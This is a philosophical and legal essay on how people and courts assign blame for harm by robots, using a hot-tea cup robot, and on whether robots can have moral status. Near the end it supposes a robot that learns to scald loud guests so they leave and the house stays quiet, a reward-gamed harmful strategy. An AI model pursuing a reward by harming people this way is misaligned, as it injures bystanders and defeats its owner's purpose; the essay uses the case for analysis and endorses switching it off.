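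Horstmann and Krämer (2022), in *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction*, gave 394 people an online quiz in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, either praised or insulted their performance. Some participants were told that a programmer had fixed the feedback in advance, and others that Pepper decided freely what to say. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first group rated Pepper's responsibility at 1.48 on average and the second at 1.97, and this difference in belief explained about 9% of the variation in the ratings. Both averages are low, so people mostly held the programmers responsible even when they thought Pepper had chosen its words. Yet the insults lowered participants' opinion of Pepper about as much in the first group as in the second.

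Labels can also affect blame. In *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023), 145 people read about accidents such as a metal rod impaling a factory worker's shoulder. They blamed an "autonomous robot" 0.29 points more on a seven-point scale than a "machine" that had done the same thing. The label did not change how much they blamed the manager responsible for safety.

People still blame owners when their robots act alone. Washington and Friedman (2025), in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, told 179 Americans about a robot that attacked a man in its owner's garden. When the man was an elderly neighbour with dementia, participants blamed the owner more than the robot, by 0.98 points out of seven. When he was a criminal, they praised the owner less than the robot, by 0.69 points. Employers received less praise than their employees but also less blame, so participants treated the robot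 more like a pet than an employee.

People's ratings of intention don't always change with their ratings of responsibility. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments with stories about robots and people. When the stories used mental language about the robot, participants held it more responsible for bad results than for good ones, but rated its actions as equally intentional. After the researchers removed that language and clarified the question about responsibility, participants attributed more intention and praise for good results. An earlier comparison, *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, found no overall difference in how intentional people considered human and humanoid behaviour. These ratings are weak evidence about what a robot intends, since wording alone can change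 them.

Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one experiment in which an automated driver received less blame than its human partner when both made mistakes, and another in which automated drivers received more. One explanation is that people respond mainly to who broke a rule. In three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Meier, Wylie and Laham found that agents that violated a norm received more blame, whether they were human or machine. More blame for one agent was also associated with less for the other. But people do not divide a fixed amount of blame. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, Schoenherr and Thomson asked students to rate the responsibility of operators, developers and AI for failures, and the ratings added up to more than 100%.

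### Grades of intent in law

Courts need a more settled method because the same injury can be a serious crime or no crime, depending on the mental state of the person who caused it. Ashton sets out the main grades of mental state, drawing mostly on British and American law. The examples below involve a host, a guest and a cup of hot tea.

| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The harm is the person's aim, or a means to it | She throws the tea at the guest |
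| Oblique intent | The harm is not her aim, but she knows it is virtually certain | She whips away the tablecloth as a trick, knowing the tea will land on him |
| Recklessness | She knows of an unreasonable risk and takes it | She slides the full cup across the table to him |
| Negligence | She misses a risk that a reasonable person would notice | She leaves the cup by his elbow without looking |

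Direct intent doesn't require the outcome to be likely or welcome. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill. When a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, a court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing it.

Oblique intent matters more for robots, because they are more likely to cause harm as a side effect than to aim at it. Ward and colleagues' test doesn't count a foreseen side effect as intended, but the law can, and in some cases that intent is enough for a murder conviction. Ashton adds that oblique intent should be easier to prove in a program, since the court doesn't have to work out exactly what the program aimed at.

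Recklessness is harder to apply, partly because a tiny risk becomes a large one when a machine takes it often enough. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scalding someone on any given delivery. A household that gets three deliveries a day could expect an accident about once every nine years. A company with 1,000 such robots, each making three deliveries a day, has a 26% chance of at least one accident every day. The householder might reasonably accept the risk, while the company knows that people will get hurt.

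Juries have to infer what a person foresaw, but engineers can sometimes look up what a robot predicted. If a robot went ahead after its planner had put the chance of a spill at 99%, the record of that prediction would be better evidence than most courts get about a human defendant. Many trained policies make no such prediction, so the record would show neither knowledge nor awareness of a risk. At most, the remaining question would be whether the robot fell below some standard of reasonable behaviour. Ashton leaves open whether that standard should be a reasonable person's or a reasonable robot's.

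### Using someone else to do harm

A robot is not a legal person and can't commit a crime, so courts have to look for a person who is responsible. If an owner means her robot to hurt someone and it does, she is guilty just as if she had used a hammer. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who gets another person to carry out a crime is also guilty of it herself if that person doesn't know what they are doing. Suppose a host knows that her robot will pour tea over whoever is sitting in the green chair. She asks a guest who doesn't know this to press the button that sends a drink to another guest in that chair. The host is guilty of the crime, with the first guest as her innocent agent and the robot as her tool.

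The doctrine covers only harm that the person behind it intended. Someone less involved can be guilty as an accomplice, for helping or encouraging another person's crime. Ashton points out that a robot can't have an accomplice, because an accomplice's guilt depends on the other party having committed a crime and a robot can't commit one. An owner who knew that her robot would probably hurt somebody, but did not want it to, could not be its accomplice. A prosecutor would have to show that she herself was reckless or negligent.

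The most difficult cases are what the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch call hard AI crimes. In these, a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it with the required state of mind. Nobody told the machine to do it; it learned the behaviour in training.

### One scald and three goal sources

Suppose the cup robot carries a full cup of hot tea to the dining table, brakes sharply and spills tea on a guest's arm.

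If the householder told the robot to bring the tea, an investigator would probably start with her. She may have known that the robot brakes hard, ignored a warning in the manual about hot drinks, or told it to hurry. If she wanted the guest to get burned, she had direct intent and the robot was her tool. But if she made an ordinary request to a robot sold for fetching drinks, she has probably done nothing wrong, even though the goal came from her.

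The selecting robot brought the tea because its designers put "bring drink" on its list and wrote a rule that selected it when someone sat down. Nobody in the house asked for anything, so the question is what the designers knew when they wrote the software. A Singapore court took this approach in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute about automated currency trading that Ashton describes. A programmer had set an extreme price for a trading program to offer when it had no market data. Nine months later a fault at the exchange cut off the data, and the program made trades at about 250 times the market rate. Because the programs involved always gave the same output for the same input, the court asked what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the price. By analogy, the court would ask what the cup robot's designers believed about full cups when they wrote its braking rule.

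People taught the trained robot to deliver drinks by comparing recordings. Suppose they preferred fast deliveries, and every cup in the recordings was empty. It would be unfair to blame them, because they answered honestly about what they saw. The engineers who ran the training chose empty cups and then sold a robot that would carry full ones. They did not intend the scald, and may never have imagined this accident, but a reasonable engineer would have tested the robot with water in the cup.

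Some philosophers argue that cases like the last one leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed because nobody could predict what the machine had learned. The argument is most convincing when the behaviour is bizarre. For a spill, the engineers only needed to foresee the kind of accident, not when it would happen or to whom. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* applies to harm from AI a psychological model in which blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether someone was obliged and able to prevent it. The engineers were both. Compensation needn't wait until blame is settled. Owners often have to pay for what their dogs do, and a legislature could make robot manufacturers pay for scalds regardless of what anyone foresaw.

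Tracing the goal to its source can still lead an investigator to the wrong person. In all three versions, the goal of having tea on the table was harmless. The injury came from the sharp braking, which training could have produced even in the robot that was following an instruction. In that case, the householder set the goal but the engineers determined how the robot braked, just as Carro and Lagnado's user asked for money and the AI chose to steal it. It is better to find the layer at which the harmful feature entered, and ask who determined that layer and who could have changed it. The householder may be the easiest person to find, since she was in the room. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the tendency to put too much blame on the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone".

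### Whether the robot could be to blame

None of this rules out that the robot itself can share the blame. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that it can't, because engineers have manipulated it. According to *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, their argument is that designers give a robot goals and values it can't shed, so it is like a person whose character was created by manipulators. On their view, neither is responsible for what that character leads to.

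The argument combines two separate claims, that engineers design a robot's goals and that the robot cannot shed them. The first is false of the robot that learned to bring the left-hand cup. If design were the only reason to excuse a robot, a mistake in its training could make it blameworthy, even though the mistake gives it no more control over its goals than a successful design would have. The robot's inability to shed its goals is a better reason to excuse it, and it applies whether those goals came from an instruction, a list or training.

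People can't give up all their goals either, so the argument needs an account of how much revision is enough. A more modest condition is that a person can be blamed only if she can recognise reasons against what she is doing and respond to them. The host could have noticed the cup near her guest's elbow and understood why burning him mattered. The cup robot could detect an arm near the cup and slow down, but unless it also represents injury as a reason against the delivery, its makers have only added another limit on its movements. Retraining it after the accident would, like a repair, change its behaviour without implying that it deserved the treatment.

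Blaming the robot may also cause practical problems. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* reports that people perceive more intention in a robot's face when they have emotional information about the robot. It warns that people may then wrongly hold robots responsible while no one is properly accountable for the harm. Dawtry and Callan's results are slightly reassuring, because people who blamed the robot more did not blame the safety manager any less.

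### What moral status requires

Blame concerns what someone has done to others, while moral status concerns whether others can wrong a being, so that it matters for its own sake and not just as someone's property. People seem to tie the two to different mental abilities. Dawtry and Callan describe a theory on which people hold beings responsible if they can plan and choose, and protect beings that can feel. In their second experiment, the label "autonomous robot" increased ratings of planning and choice and, with them, blame, but it did not increase ratings of feeling.

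Many philosophers also think that moral protection depends on feeling. Peter Singer holds that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Kicking a stone along a road does not harm it, because the stone cannot feel anything. On this view, the source of a robot's goals is irrelevant to its moral status. If failing to deliver the cup made the robot miserable, its misery would count even if a programmer had typed in the goal. A robot that felt nothing would have no interests, even if it had worked out and endorsed its goals for itself.

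The competing view is that robust agency can be enough for moral status. A robustly agentic system has something like beliefs, desires and intentions of its own and uses them to plan, whereas Butlin's minimal agents only had to produce outputs that lead to rewards. Stricter versions also require the system to be able to assess and revise its goals. Peter Carruthers has argued that frustrating a creature's desires can harm it even if it has no conscious experience. Events would matter to such a creature because it wants some things to happen and not others.

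David Chalmers challenges the view that only pleasure and suffering matter morally by imagining beings, which he calls Vulcans, that are conscious and have serious projects but never feel pleasure or pain. It seems plainly wrong to kill one merely for convenience. This suggests that frustrated projects can matter without unpleasant feelings, but because Vulcans are conscious, it doesn't show that such projects can matter without any experience. A defender of robust agency as a basis for moral status needs a case in which a being has no conscious experience and still seems to be a victim, and people's intuitions about such cases are much weaker.

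Without a demanding standard of agency, the second view would also give moral status to far too many things. A thermostat works towards 20 degrees, but opening a window does not wrong it. The three cup robots probably don't meet that standard either. None of them can assess its own goals, and it is unclear whether the trained robot wants the cup on the table or is only disposed to put it there.

### Whether a supplied goal can matter to the robot

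Suppose a later cup robot met the standard for robust agency. Even if all its goals came from other people, an unfinished delivery might be a loss for the robot as well as for them.

Neither the origin of a desire nor the fact that it benefits others stops it from grounding an interest. Evolution supplied hunger and the desire for company, and upbringing shaped them, yet a hungry child has her own interest in eating. Hunger serves the child by keeping her alive, while the robot's goal serves the householder. But parents' concern for their children is also inherited and mainly serves someone else, and preventing a mother from protecting her son still harms her.

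The comparison removes an objection but doesn't establish that the robot has an interest. A child feels hunger and a mother feels fear, so someone who thinks that only feeling counts can explain both cases without giving any weight to the desires themselves. It is also unclear whether people always benefit from getting what they want. Derek Parfit imagined someone who meets a sick stranger on a train and hopes that she recovers. They never meet again, and years later she recovers without his knowing. His desire has been fulfilled, but his life does not seem to have gone any better. If that is right, a robot that has the goal of putting a cup on the table does not benefit merely because the cup ends up there.

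If supplied goals did ground interests, how the robot held them would matter. An instructed robot's goal may depend on the request, like the goals in Levesque and colleagues' definition that an agent can drop when the reason for them disappears. When the householder says "never mind", the robot no longer has the goal of bringing the cup, so cancelling the request frustrates nothing. Locking the robot in a cupboard before it had brought the cup would frustrate the goal, because the request would still stand. For the selecting robot, switching from "bring cup" to "recharge" might be no more of a loss than changing an order is for a diner. A learned goal could persist whatever anyone said. If training had made the robot want cups on tables for their own sake, it would still want this after the householder said "never mind", but could no longer have it.

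This has three odd results. A company could create a million interests in having cups on tables by copying one trained network into a million robots. It could also make its robots well off by training them to want cups to stay wherever they already are. And a robot that wanted only to do housework would be better off the more housework its owner gave it, a conclusion that invites suspicion because it suits the owner. The view that only feeling counts avoids the first two results for robots that feel nothing, but it still leads to the third if a company builds a robot that feels enjoyment when it scrubs floors.

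Raising a person to be content as a servant can wrong her even if she gets everything she wants, because it keeps her from considering other lives. A robot built for housework may never have had a comparable ability for anyone to suppress. The objection to building such a robot is stronger if its makers could easily have given it the ability to question its goals but chose not to in order to keep it obedient. It is still unclear whether leaving out an ability can wrong a robot that never had it.

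### Intending, deserving blame and being wronged

These verdicts are easiest to confuse when the robot does something that looks malicious. Suppose a robot earns reward when the house is quiet. It learns that guests leave after it spills hot tea on them, and starts spilling tea whenever they talk loudly. If the guests were going to leave anyway, it would deliver the tea safely.

| Who spilled the tea | Intended the scald? | To blame? | Can be wronged? |
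|---|---|---|---|
| A host who throws it at a guest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A host who carelessly knocks it over | No | Yes | Yes |
| A baby who grabs the cup | No | No | Yes |
| The robot that wants a quiet house | Yes, by Ward and colleagues' test | Doubtful | Disputed |

The careless host can deserve blame without intending harm, and the baby has full moral status without being capable of deserving blame. The robot passes the counterfactual test because scalding the guests is its means of getting a quiet house. Yet it may not know that burns hurt or that hurting people is wrong, and it may have no feelings or interests that anyone could harm.

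The robot's owner would be right to switch it off at once, without first settling any of the disputed questions. She would likewise keep a dog that had started to bite visitors away from people, without thinking that it deserved punishment. But because the dog can suffer, she would also owe it humane treatment while she did so. If it turned out that the robot could be wronged, she would owe it similar consideration, however dangerous it was and whoever had given it the goal of a quiet house.
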